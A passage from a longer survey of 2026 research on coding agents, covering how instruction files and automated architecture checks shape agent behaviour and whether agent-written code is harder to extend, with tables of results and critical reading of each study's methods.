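In the precedent experiment, agents followed a written rule over six contrary examples in 59 of 60 runs, but that project was tiny and the rule was about one detail. Microsoft's code editor VS Code has a file of rules, `copilot-instructions.md`, that covers how to compile the project, how to format short functions and how the source code divides into layers. The lowest layer, `base`, holds general utilities. Above it come `platform` (shared services), `editor` (the text editor) and `workbench` (the application around the editor). As with OpenAI's layers, `workbench` may normally use code from `base`, but `base` may not use code from `workbench`. The file also forbids components from using each other's storage keys, the names under which they save their data.

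Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, uses this file to show how software can turn such sentences into checks.

### From a sentence to a graph

ContextCov splits an instruction file into single rules and has a language model rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only. For rules about commands, such as VS Code's ban on `npm run compile`, ContextCov blocks the command when the agent tries to run it. For rules about architecture, Claude Code writes a short program that inspects a dependency graph.

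To build the graph, ContextCov reads the import statements in the source files. Each module becomes a point, and each import becomes an arrow from the importing module to the imported one. A layering check then only has to look for arrows that point to a higher layer. Here is a simplified version:

```python
LAYERS = ["base", "platform", "editor", "workbench"]

def check(graph):
    for importer, imported in graph.edges:
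        if LAYERS.index(layer(imported)) > LAYERS.index(layer(importer)):
            print(f"{importer} must not import {imported}")
```

If a file in `base` imports a function from `workbench`, the check compares position 3 with position 0 and reports the import.

Sharma's own example is about where a file belongs. An agent has to add a function that tidies up file paths. The code that needs it is in `workbench`, so the agent creates the new file there. The agent then gets a message like this one (reworded slightly):

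```text
Architectural violation: src/vs/workbench/myNewUtility.ts
Allowed folders in workbench/: browser, services, contrib, api
Move the file into one of them, or into base/
```

Like the messages from OpenAI's linters, this one includes the repair.

The check is stricter than the sentence it came from, though. VS Code's file lists four folders to describe the layout, and ContextCov turned that description into a ban. In Sharma's scenario the existing caller is in `workbench/common`, which isn't one of the four folders, so the check would also flag that existing code. This is partly deliberate, since ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly on the theory that a developer can correct a false alarm but won't notice a missed violation. When Sharma ran the generated checks on 12 Python projects, they raised 5,435 alarms about existing code, and about 17% of a sample of 384 were wrong.

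An agent can also pass the check but put code in the wrong layer. If it puts the path function in `workbench/services`, the folder is allowed and no import goes the wrong way. But the function belongs in `base`, because other layers may need it. The text editor can't import from a higher layer, so the next agent that needs the function in the editor may write a second copy.

Sharma separates rules that a program can verify, such as those on import directions, circular dependencies and file locations, from rules that depend on intent, such as the ban on using another component's storage keys. For example, if the settings component reads `terminal.integrated.fontSize`, which belongs to the terminal, the key is only text in the code and creates no import. A reviewer has to know what a storage key is and which component owns this one to notice the violation. ContextCov gives such cases to a language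 model, whose verdict is a warning and doesn't block the change.

### What the checks changed

The VS Code cases are illustrations that Sharma based partly on conversations with an agent about how it would handle such tasks. The measurements come from SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from the 12 Python projects. Those projects had no instruction files, so a language model wrote one for each from existing contribution guides and tool settings. The agent used GPT-5.2.

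| Help the agent received | Final changes that broke no rule | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| The file, plus comments from a second model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| The file, plus messages from the checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

An agent with only the instruction file broke at least one rule in a third of its changes. With the checks, it broke no command or architecture rules, and all the remaining violations concerned code style.

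The checks that sent the messages also scored the changes, so the third row mainly shows that agents fix what a program reports to them. The second row is less reliable. Sharma gives the same figures, 151 clean changes and an average of 1.01 faults, for both the checks' and the second model's verdicts on these changes. Two different judges are unlikely to agree so exactly, and one set of numbers may be a copy of the other. The claim that a model's comments made compliance worse needs another experiment.

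### Instructions in real commits

Benchmarks use instruction files written for the test. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) instead examines 6,541 commits that agents made in 268 public repositories, together with the instruction file in force at the time. For each instruction that leaves visible evidence in the files, a language model wrote a script to test whether a commit followed it. The study could evaluate 2,053 instructions this way.

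On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of relevant commits. They followed 54.4% of instructions in every relevant commit and never followed 37.3%. Instructions about architecture averaged 38.2%, among the lowest of any category, but there were only 40 of them and the difference from other categories was not statistically significant.

The agents' behavior was probably less sharply split between "always" and "never" than the results suggest. Voria and colleagues checked 94 of the accepted scripts by hand and found that 27 didn't test the instruction properly. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the instruction as a requirement, so that a script demanded one particular filename. Such a script fails every commit, even when the agent follows the instruction. The "always" group may also be too large, because the study had no comparison group without the instructions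 and agents may do some of these things anyway. Half of the instructions also had three or fewer relevant commits.

A controlled experiment avoids these problems but tests a very artificial rule. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told Claude Code to start every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the instruction, agents never wrote the comment in 1,669 functions. McMillan then varied the configuration file's length from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule around, spread the guidance over several files and added a second file that forbade comments inside functions. Over 1,650 sessions, none of these changes had a detectable effect.

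This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's account of its oversized AGENTS.md, because McMillan padded the file with unrelated material and measured one simple rule, whereas OpenAI's agents had to weigh many rules that were all marked as important. Teams can probably worry less about a rule's position in the file and more about how many other rules compete with it.

The largest effect McMillan measured was within sessions, where the odds that an agent would include the comment fell by about 5.6% with each further function it wrote. If the decline were steady, an agent that included the comment 90% of the time at first (an invented figure) would include it 79% of the time fifteen functions later. The real decline was uneven, varied by task and did not appear on one of the three longer tasks. McMillan also noticed it only during the analysis, so it is tentative. If it holds, end-of-session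 checks are most useful after long sessions.

### Rules that were never true

Agents can only be blamed for breaking a rule if the code followed it before. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) compared instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects with the code they describe. The files were good guides to the code's layout. They named 41,090 folders and files, and an estimated 2.2% of these references were wrong.

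The dependency rules did worse. Ghimire and Damian found 184 rules that a program could check, such as a ban on importing the database layer into the user interface. At least 33 (18%) were already broken on the day they were written. In 26 of these, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. One team was removing MUI, a library of ready-made interface parts, and instructed agents not to import it. The code had 132 MUI imports when the rule was written and 74 at the end of the study. Another project banned a standard Go library from its business code, which imported it 107 times both when the rule was written and later.

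These rules describe the architecture a team wants. A new colleague who finds 107 counterexamples to a rule will ask somebody about them, but an agent has to choose between following the rules file and following the existing code.

Ghimire and Damian confirmed new violations in only 14 of the 7,480 commits that could have broken a rule. The rate was 0.29% for commits with a visible trace of an agent and 0.16% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. They estimate that it would take about 54,000 commits to tell whether the difference is real. These low rates are hard to compare with Voria and colleagues' 38.2% for architecture, because the two studies count different things. A commit that adds no imports automatically obeys every ban on imports, while an agent has to act to follow an instruction to put new code in a certain folder.

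### When the file and the code disagree

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* tests whether agents follow the instruction file or the existing code when the two conflict. The researchers built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another, such as `print` in the file and a logging library in the code. They then asked Claude Code and Codex CLI to add a feature.

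The agents followed the file in 90.1% of 720 choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final message in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rarely mentioned it. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

The researchers attribute the result to the harness, which passes the instruction file to the model as an instruction and the code as tool output. Model makers train models to rank tool output below instructions, so that a malicious sentence hidden in a file can't take control of the agent. The results fit this explanation but don't test it separately, because the instruction file always arrived as an instruction.

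Adding one sentence to the user's personal instruction file reversed the result. The sentence told agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex CLI stopped rewriting old code, and all tests passed.

This is a good fix for an out-of-date file, the only situation in the experiment, but it could do harm during a migration. If an agent found 132 imports of MUI and a rule against MUI, this sentence would encourage it to add another import. Ghimire and Damian suggest that a rule should state the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. For example, it might say that new code must not import MUI and that old imports will stay until somebody replaces them. Neither study tested such wording, but it would remove the contradiction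 between the file and the code.

### Does the form of the guidance matter?

In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had six models build a small task manager from the same architecture, described in five formats: ordinary prose, diagrams with a list of constraints, a formal description of the web interface, a notation for software architecture, and TypeScript declarations of what each part must offer. The main rule was that the services for users, tasks, comments and so on must never call each other. They could only publish events, such as "comment added", that other services could react to.

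Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the test, scored between 8.33 and 8.50 out of 10 with every format. The gap between the best and worst format was 1.67 points for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.42 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Canedo concludes that structured formats mostly help weaker models, but the gap was slightly larger for GPT-5 than for GPT-5-mini. Each score is an average of three runs, and two Sonnet runs with the same format could differ by more than two points. The clearest result was for the smallest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which built a third of the 25 required web addresses from prose and all of them from the TypeScript declarations.

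Sonnet also built the program three times with no architecture guidance. It produced every required feature but never used events, and its score fell from 8.42 to 5.08. The judge, another copy of Sonnet, was marking these programs against a design the agent had never seen, so a low score was almost inevitable. For a program this small, one shared store might be the better choice. The comparison does show that an agent won't arrive at a team's preferred structure unless somebody describes it.

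*Context Before Code* (2026), an experience report on building two systems, reports that role checks, which decide whether a user may do something, were usually missing unless the prompt specified them.

Even a request that doesn't mention architecture can settle some of it. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three different prompts:

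| The prompt asked for | Result | Lines | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from a list of common questions | A loader for the list and a chat handler | 141 | 2 |
| Answers as structured data, with validation | Also a schema, automatic retries and a fallback reply | 472 | 4 |
| An agent that can search, look up accounts and pass customers to a person | A registry of tools, a loop that runs them and a database | 827 | 6 |

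Konrad and colleagues overstate the similarity of these prompts when they describe them as the same task in different words. A bot that looks up accounts does more than one that answers common questions, and most of the extra code follows from the extra features. They built each version once and present the comparison as an illustration. The third prompt didn't mention a database, but the agent chose SQLite, wrote the code around it and left no record of the decision. A reviewer looking at the working chatbot might not realise that the agent had made a choice.

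### The same instruction in two architectures

The architecture can limit the effect of an instruction. Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 sixty change requests in a row, each adding or revising a business rule in one part of a web application. One version of the application used Spring, a common Java framework, where a rule is usually a few more lines in an existing method. The other used OfficeFloor, where a developer builds each request handler as a chain of small functions, so adding a rule means writing a function and linking it into the chain.

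With no advice about structure, 34.4% of all changes to the Spring version landed in a single file. When the prompt included the formula that would score the structure, this fell to 12.2%. The OfficeFloor version started at 10.6%, and the formula, a general request for well-structured code and an automatic quality check all had little effect, since they were meant to spread the code out and it already was.

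Only a second agent that reviewed each change made a clear difference there. It suggested merging related functions, which raised the share in the busiest file to 15.4%. A reviewer can propose rebuilding the existing chain, which an instruction about how to add a rule leaves unchanged.

Sagenschneider is affiliated with OfficeFloor and used one codebase per framework, so the results may not extend to other programs in either style. But he also reports findings that count against his own framework. A fresh agent recovered slightly more of the business rules from the Spring code, and changes to that code were a little cheaper and faster. Better-distributed code also didn't protect older features. At least 98% of the late changes implemented their own rule correctly in every set-up, but in the Spring version the share of late states in which all the earlier rules still worked fell from 26.7%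 without structural advice to 3.3% with the formula. These shares varied greatly between runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### What neither rules nor checks reach

A written rule is often enough when it is specific, applies to the code the agent is writing now, and doesn't conflict with a higher-ranking instruction. The ID format and the `// @tracked` comment are rules like this, though agents still sometimes forget them. A rule that every session must follow for years, such as the direction of imports between layers, needs a check, because one forgotten case breaks the layering. The broken rules Ghimire and Damian describe suggest running the check on the day the team writes the rule. If it finds 107 violations, the team needs to plan a migration.

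Of the 357 sentences that stated a dependency rule in Ghimire and Damian's sample, only 176 were precise enough for a program to check. Import checkers also miss connections that don't use imports. In 11 of Canedo's 90 programs, the import checker found no violation, but the judge gave a low mark for how well the program followed the constraints. In some of these, one service received another as an input when the program started and called it directly, without importing it.

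Other rules aren't written down. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Tiktoken, OpenAI's library for splitting text into tokens. Tiktoken's encoding function repairs certain malformed characters before trying again, and a comment explains why. An agent added a way to encode text in chunks that called the same encoder without the repair. The new code passed all 18 tests for the task.

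He and colleagues built a tool that searches a project for such unwritten norms, checks them against the code and gives them to the agent. Across three models, compliance with requirements such as adding a changelog entry was 32% to 45% higher with the tool than without it. The increase was much smaller for norms about behaviour, like the one the Tiktoken change broke.

The web shop's rule that the pricing module computes every price is somewhere in between. The team can write it down, but a check on imports would miss the copies, and so would OpenAI's layer check. A check for the arithmetic wouldn't do much better, because a program can't tell from a multiplication by 0.9 whether the number is a discount, a tax adjustment or the weight of a parcel.

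## Three experiments on the cost of the next change

Three experiments tested how existing code affects the cost of the next change. In each, people or agents did the same task starting from different versions of the code. Across the experiments, the versions differed in who wrote them, whether the author had an AI assistant, and how tidy the code was.

### One benchmark task, two pull requests

CodeThread is a method for turning tasks from existing benchmarks into pairs of changes. An early version of the experiment appeared in *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?* (2026), presented at ICML, a machine learning conference.

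An ordinary benchmark task consists of a real repository, a description of a bug or a missing feature, and hidden tests that pass once somebody has dealt with it. CodeThread goes back one step. It takes functions that the task concerns and deletes their contents, leaving only the name and the inputs. Here is one from astropy, a Python library for astronomers, that combines two tables of numbers side by side:

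```python
def _cstack(left, right):
    pass
```

The first pull request fills the function in again. In the human version, CodeThread restores the original code. In the agent version, an agent writes the function from a language model's description of the original. The description lists the inputs, the result, the possible errors, the edge cases and the steps, but not the code.

The second pull request is the original benchmark task. An agent attempts it twice, once on top of the human's function and once on top of the agent-written one, and hidden tests determine whether each attempt succeeds. The same model makes both attempts, so the main difference is who wrote the underlying code. When an agent's first change also happened to solve the second task, the researchers dropped that task for that model.

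The experiment covers 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. All four models are well behind those that companies use at the end of 2026. They worked in SWE-agent, a research harness, with a limit of 250 steps and $3 per task. This table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the agent builds on agent-written code instead of human-written code:

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
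|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −1.4 | −3.2 | −2.9 | −4.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 0.0 | +2.8 | −13.8 | −2.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −8.0 | +0.7 | −11.1 | −4.3 |
| FeatBench | +5.8 | −11.7 | −9.5 | −7.5 |

Success rates fell in 12 of the 16 combinations, rose in three and stayed the same in one. The three rises amount to four extra solved tasks, two of them by GPT-5 on SWE-bench Pro. Some of the drops also reflect only a few tasks, such as GPT-5's 11.7-point drop on FeatBench, from nine solved tasks to seven. The researchers give the largest drop as 13.1 points, slightly less than GLM's 13.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which comes from only 58 tasks. The best-supported large drops are on SWE-bench Pro, where Claude solved 141 of 313 tasks on human code and 116 on agent code, and GLM solved 179 of 397 on human code and 135 on agent code.

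Added up over all the combinations, agents solved about 53% of the tasks on human-written code and about 48% on agent-written code.

The gap also depended on the type of task, and refactoring had the worst results. This may be because refactoring has to preserve existing behaviour exactly, so a small deviation in the agent's first version can make the tests fail.

### Where the two versions disagreed

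In 454 cases (a case is one model on one task), the agent succeeded on only one version of the code. That was the human-written version in 292 cases and the agent-written version in 162.

Those 162 cases suggest that some of the 292 are due to chance, since an agent that attempts the same task twice on identical code will sometimes succeed once and fail once. If chance produces about as many disagreements in each direction, roughly 130 of the 292 (292 minus 162) reflect a real disadvantage of building on agent-written code.

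The researchers then looked for features that could predict which version would win. They used a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each feature shifts the odds while holding the others fixed. It covered 405 of the disagreements and twelve features, and these are the most informative ones:

| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's first step changed input checks or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15 to 2.92 |
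| The second step added more lines on the agent's code | 1.88 | 1.02 to 3.46 |
| The task was easier for the other three models | 1.42 | 1.12 to 1.78 |
| The agent's first step had higher cyclomatic complexity | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| The agent's first step had more deeply nested logic | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.48 |
| The agent's first step had more lines | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |

An odds ratio of 1 means that a feature makes no difference, and a higher ratio favours the human's code. If the human's code would otherwise win half of the disagreements, an odds ratio of 1.83 would raise its share to about 65%.

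So the standard measures of maintainability explained very little. The ICML paper found that complexity and verbosity grew more on agent-written code, but neither separated the tasks that failed from those that succeeded. Similarly, erosion in SlopCodeBench barely predicted whether an agent would pass the next checkpoint. The intervals are wide, though, and complexity and length tend to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression. Either could still have a moderate effect. The whole model explains only a small part of the outcomes.

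What did matter was a kind of change that no complexity measure registers. Here is an invented example from the web shop. The first pull request adds a function that looks up the price of shipping:

```python
PRICES = {"DE": 5, "FR": 8}

# The human's version
def shipping_price(country):
    return PRICES[country]           # "US" raises a KeyError

# The agent's version
def shipping_price(country):
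    return PRICES.get(country, 0)    # "US" costs 0 euros
```

Both functions are one line long and have a cyclomatic complexity of 1. Both give the right price for Germany and France. Then the second pull request asks for a message when the shop doesn't deliver to a country, and the agent writes:

```python
try:
    price = shipping_price(country)
except KeyError:
    show("We don't deliver to this country")
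```

This works on the human's version, but on the agent's version the error never occurs, the message never appears, and a customer in the United States gets free shipping from Europe.

The researchers call this a silent fallback, and count it together with two related changes: adding or removing a check that stops the function early, and raising or catching errors differently. In one real case, a C function returned zero when it failed to move some data. The agent's version looked for certain words in the error message and, if it found them, printed the error and carried on. In a TypeScript project, the agent's first step gave a menu option a `disabled` property that the human's code didn't have, so clicking the option no longer opened its dialog box. The second step added another option and copied the faulty property to it, just as agents copied local style in the precedent experiment.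 All nine tests failed because they were waiting for the dialog.

These deviations tend to stay. The researchers had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, examine 262 of the 292 cases where only the human's code led to success, leaving out 30 where the agent's first step was equivalent to the human's. The second step left the deviation unchanged in 86% of the cases examined and fully corrected it in 7%. The model traced the failing test back to the deviation in only 54 cases, or 21%. It classified 195 of the failures as unrelated, and the researchers haven't worked out what caused them. If about 160 of the failures are noise, as the mirror-image cases suggest, then 54 is a decent share of the rest.

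A person checked 50 of the model's labels for the type of deviation and agreed in 48 cases about whether the deviation concerned input checks or error handling. A second model's labels gave a similar odds ratio, 1.70. That check didn't cover the verdicts about what caused each failure, which are harder to make.

### Whose behaviour counts as correct

The design gives the human's code an advantage. The hidden tests for the second step come from a project that already contained the human's function, so they check for that function's behaviour. An agent that returns an empty list where the human returned nothing may have made a good choice, but its code still fails the tests. In an existing project this would often be a real problem, because other code relies on the old behaviour. In a new program, though, later tests would be written to match the agent's choice. The five-point gap therefore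 probably overstates how much worse agent code is to build on in a new repository.

The descriptions may also cause some of the deviations. The `_cstack` description includes an instruction to raise an error when the two tables have incompatible dimensions, but none of the steps it lists does so. An agent that follows this instruction may add a check that the original never had.

Memorization may also favor the human's code. The benchmarks consist largely of public repositories, and a model that saw a project's real fix in training may reproduce it more easily when the surrounding code matches what it saw.

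The chain has only two steps. The researchers expect the deviations to compound over longer chains because so few disappear, but they didn't test this.

### Developers extending code by strangers

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, asked human developers to extend the code instead. The two-phase experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. All worked on a small Java web application for finding recipes, with about 2,500 lines of code, some of it deliberately untidy.

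In the first phase, participants produced 76 finished solutions that added a time-related feature to the recipe search. They wrote 39 of these with an AI assistant and the rest without one. In the second phase, 75 new people each received one of these solutions at random and extended the search to take account of cost. They were not allowed to use AI. Forty worked on code written with an assistant, and 35 on code written without one.

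Only the second phase was randomised. In the first, the researchers let people who liked assistants use them, since someone who dislikes or depends on a tool might break the rules. The two groups therefore differ in other ways. The group with assistants had more Java beginners, but its median time was still 30.7% shorter.

| Second phase | Code written with an assistant | Code written without | 95% interval for the difference |
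|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −90 to +38 minutes |
| CodeHealth, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | −0.03 to +0.12 |
| Lines that the tests run | 70% | 70% | −1 to +1 points |
| Developers' rating of their own productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.40 to +0.10 |

CodeHealth is a score from the static analysis company CodeScene that deducts points for more than 25 kinds of code smell. Borg works for CodeScene. The researchers lowered two of the score's thresholds so that it would detect differences in such small programs.

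None of the four differences is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two kinds of code are equally easy to extend. The interval for time runs from an hour and a half faster to 38 minutes slower, and 38 minutes is 22% of the control group's median. Before the experiment, Borg and colleagues calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With 75 people, the chance was about 57%, and for a small effect it was 17%.

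Completion times also depended on much besides the code. About half the participants took breaks, so the researchers replaced many of the recorded times with the participants' own estimates. Many developers were new to Java or hadn't used it for years, and spent hours installing tools and reading documentation. One participant in the second phase needed 90 minutes in total but thought that the code changes "probably took me less than 5 minutes", so the first developer's work on the code could hardly have affected the other 85.

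Borg and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with an explicit prior assumption and gives a probability for each conclusion, focusing on code from habitual users of assistants. There was a 76% probability that this code was faster to extend under a neutral assumption, but under 40% with a pessimistic one, so the data on time are too weak to settle the question. The CodeHealth result was steadier. Code that a habitual user had written with an assistant scored about 0.10 points higher after the second change, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.19, which is a real but very small advantage on a ten-point scale.

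The averages hide some differences in style. Developers who extended the assisted code made an already complex method worse in 55% of solutions, against 31% in the control group. They also introduced a long compound condition in 18% of solutions, against 3%, usually because the earlier code already checked whether the user had entered a search term or a time, and the second developer added the cost to the same condition. But they removed complex methods more often, and the control group more often added long lists of simple parameters. These differences roughly cancel out in the CodeHealth scores.

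Some problems came from later developers. In the second phase, one experienced developer restructured only part of the code and admitted that this would "undoubtedly create problems for whoever comes next". The next agent would find two conventions side by side, which is the situation Zhu and colleagues tested.

The data are from October 2024 to January 2025, before coding agents were common. Most of the assisted developers used GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly completed lines as they typed, and some used ChatGPT or Cursor. Borg and colleagues saw nobody hand the whole task to an agent. A few came close, including one who let Cline do most of the work and steered it like a new colleague. Even then, a person read the code and decided when it was finished. The result supports the fairly narrow claim that when an experienced developer uses an assistant and stays in charge, the code probably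 isn't much harder for the next developer to change. We can infer little from it about the pull requests that 37signals' designers merged without reading.

### Clean and messy copies of the same program

In CodeThread and Echoes of AI, the two versions of the code could differ in many ways. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, tried to change only the tidiness by building six pairs of repositories. The two repositories in each pair have the same architecture and dependencies, and the same behaviour according to their tests, but one has far more violations of SonarQube's rules.

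Agents built the pairs in two ways. They made messier copies of three private repositories with tidy code by pasting helper functions back into the code that called them, duplicating logic and adding unused code. They made cleaner copies of three public repositories by fixing issues that SonarQube flagged. The tests had to pass after each round of changes. One private codebase went from 94 issues to 2,825, and the public project commons-bcel, a Java library for working with compiled programs, went from 2,711 to 694.

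The researchers then wrote 33 tasks and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, in Claude Code, do each one ten times on each half, for 660 runs in total. The task descriptions named no files or functions, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself.

The agent passed about the same share of hidden tests on the clean code (91.3%) as on the messy code (92.1%). On the clean code, however, it read 7.1% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer, and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often. Trivedi and Schmitt interpret these returns as a sign that the agent is unsure about its earlier edits.

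The savings came mostly from one kind of task:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Tokens read on clean code | Return visits on clean code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes across several modules | 14 | −10.7% | −50.8% |
| Changes in one dense, complex region | 13 | +1.8% | −20.2% |
| Control tasks in code that is identical in both halves | 6 | +3.8% | −75.0% |

Token use on the control tasks differed by 3.8% even though the agent was working in identical code, so an overall saving of 7.1% isn't far above the noise. The −75% is even less meaningful because it comes from three return visits on a single task.

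The change in tokens read ranged from −47% to +44% across tasks, and the agent read fewer tokens with the clean half in only 16 of the 27 tasks that weren't controls. Repeated runs of the same task on the same code could also differ several-fold. In one group of ten, tokens read ranged from 1.4 million to 10.6 million. Trivedi and Schmitt removed runs that were more than 50% away from their group's median, nearly a tenth of the total. This makes the averages more stable but could also remove runs in which messy code made the agent repeat work without making progress.

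Two of their examples show why cleanup helps in some places and not in others. In commons-bcel, two functions each contained a `switch` statement of several hundred lines, with a branch for every type of instruction. In the clean version, two short functions each call about ten named helpers. An agent changing how the program displays instructions could find the right helper by searching, and it read 35% fewer tokens. In Genie, which launches data-processing jobs, the cleanup left the central logic as it was and moved the code around it into more helpers. An agent adding a limit on active jobs had to find its way through these helpers, and it read 8% more tokens. Splitting up a large function seems to help an agent when the new functions' names tell it where to look.

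Comments could have distorted the comparison, since making a repository messier also removed many of them. The researchers evened out the comments in four pairs and reran the tasks five times per side. The savings from clean code stayed about the same in two pairs and grew in the other two. In one of those, the clean repository had taken 1.2% more tokens than the messy one and now took 18% fewer. Shorter files may explain part of that change.

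Both authors work for SonarSource, which sells SonarQube, and they chose the repositories and wrote the tasks themselves. Their employer would presumably have preferred a higher pass rate on clean code, which makes the finding of no difference more believable. The token savings deserve independent replication. They support Hansson's argument that tidy code saves money when agents do the work, but suggest that the savings on a single change are small.

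The pass rates also don't show whether the agent broke anything else in the repository, because the researchers ran only the new tests for each task. Such breakage would be expected in a program with three copies of the same rule.

A less formal test reached a different conclusion about success. For *Does Working with Bad Code Make Agents Worse?*, Gilboy took the starting code for nine small tasks, had a language model make it worse five times in a row, and gave each version to Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The agents succeeded 81.9% of the time when no function had a complexity above 9, and 56.2% of the time otherwise. Neither the total number of code smells nor bad variable names made a difference. In eight of the nine tasks, though, runs cost more when the starting code had a higher average complexity. Gilboy works for Sourcery, which sells automatic code review. He also seems to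 have picked the threshold after looking at the results, and the agents are old. Still, one very complex function may plausibly do more harm than many small violations spread across a repository.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What differed in the code | Who made the next change | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeThread | Human or agent author | An agent | About 5 points fewer successes on agent-written code |
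| Borg and colleagues | Author with or without an assistant | A person without AI | No detectable difference in time or quality |
| Trivedi and Schmitt | Tidy or messy, same behaviour | An agent | Same test results, about 7% fewer tokens read on tidy code |

The three results fit together better if behaviour and tidiness are treated as separate problems, rather than both as "bad code". Trivedi and Schmitt changed the tidiness of each pair but kept the behaviour the same, and the agent succeeded just as often. In CodeThread the behaviour could differ, and those differences predicted failure while the measures of tidiness didn't. An agent can apparently handle untidy code by reading more of it. It does worse when a function's behaviour differs, with no obvious sign, from what the rest of the project relies on.

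Borg and colleagues' result is compatible with this but can't confirm it. Before anybody extended a solution, it had to pass an acceptance test and a person had read it. A developer who knows the application might well stop at `PRICES.get(country, 0)` and ask why an unknown country should get free shipping.

Other explanations remain possible. CodeThread used older models, which may leave more deviations behind than current ones do, and its tests were built around the human's code. In Borg and colleagues' experiment, almost every solution scored between 8 and 9 on CodeHealth, so there was little bad code for anyone to struggle with.

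All three experiments also stop after a single further change. In Fowler's example of technical debt, cleaning up saved more time than it took only after three features, and the shop's scattered checks for shipped orders became a problem only with the sixth request. Because each pair in Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment shares an architecture, their result doesn't show what happens when the architecture itself has gone wrong, as it did at Basecamp.

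### The missing experiment

No participant in the three experiments had to extend code that a current agent had written. A developer at 37signals has to do this when working on a designer's feature, and so does anyone who joins a company whose code comes mostly from agents.

CodeThread's researchers considered adding it. They decided that recruiting developers for every task wasn't feasible, and that differences in how well people knew each codebase would be hard to control. They suggest trying it on a small selection of tasks.

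An experiment could reuse Borg and colleagues' two phases with one change, having agents write some of the first solutions and people write the others. The developers who receive these solutions shouldn't know which kind they have. Finding enough developers would be the hard part. Only 75 of the 225 people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution, so getting the 128 that the researchers originally wanted would take nearly 400 volunteers. A ready-made development environment would save much of the time that people lost installing Java. The program should also be larger than 2,500 lines, and each developer should make several changes in a row, since one change is too short for duplicated rules to cause trouble.

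The experimenters would also have to decide whether participants may use agents. Banning agents would isolate how well a person can understand the code. Allowing them would be closer to how most teams now work, but a strong agent might hide how hard the code is to understand by reading it for the participant. Borg and colleagues suspected in 2025 that their study was one of the last chances to find many developers whom AI assistants hadn't yet changed.

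## What happened to agent-written code after it was merged

Public repositories contain hundreds of thousands of changes that agents made to real software, along with a record of what happened to the code afterwards. Researchers can use these records to study later changes to the code without having to stage them in an experiment.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 commits by five coding assistants (GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin) in 6,299 GitHub repositories. They identified these commits by traces in the project history, such as a "Co-authored-by" line that a tool adds to its commit messages.

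### Before and after each commit

To decide what an assistant had added, the researchers ran static analysis on each changed file twice, once as it stood just before the commit and once just after. They skipped tests, documentation and third-party code. This is how the comparison would work for an invented commit that makes a file two lines longer:

| Warning | Before | After | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
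| Unused import | Line 3 | Line 3 | Old |
| Handler that ignores every error | None | Line 24 | Introduced |
| Unused variable | Line 40 | Gone | Fixed |
| Unused argument | Line 60 | Line 62 | Old |

The last warning moved only because lines were added above it. It counts as old because its rule and message match those of an earlier warning and its line number is close. A new warning counts against the assistant only if it's on a line that the commit changed.

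To see whether an issue lasted, Liu and colleagues analysed the same file in the repository's latest version, following it through renames, and looked for an issue under the same rule next to similar code.

The assistants introduced 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, 6.0% were faults that can make a program fail, and 4.7% were security problems. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issue, and those commits added more than 17 each on average. The share of commits that introduced issues ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini.

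The most common issue, with 41,374 cases, was an exception handler that catches every kind of error. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote one that ignored any failure to load a data file, and a maintainer fixed it within hours. That handler resembled the silent fallbacks that predicted failure in CodeThread. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, Devin wrote code that passed on an undefined variable, `cache`, and the bug remained for 42 days.

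The researchers found that 22.7% of the issues they could trace were still in the latest version. The share varied little with age, at 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those older than nine months. This suggests that issues tend to disappear early or not at all, although the older issues also came from older models.

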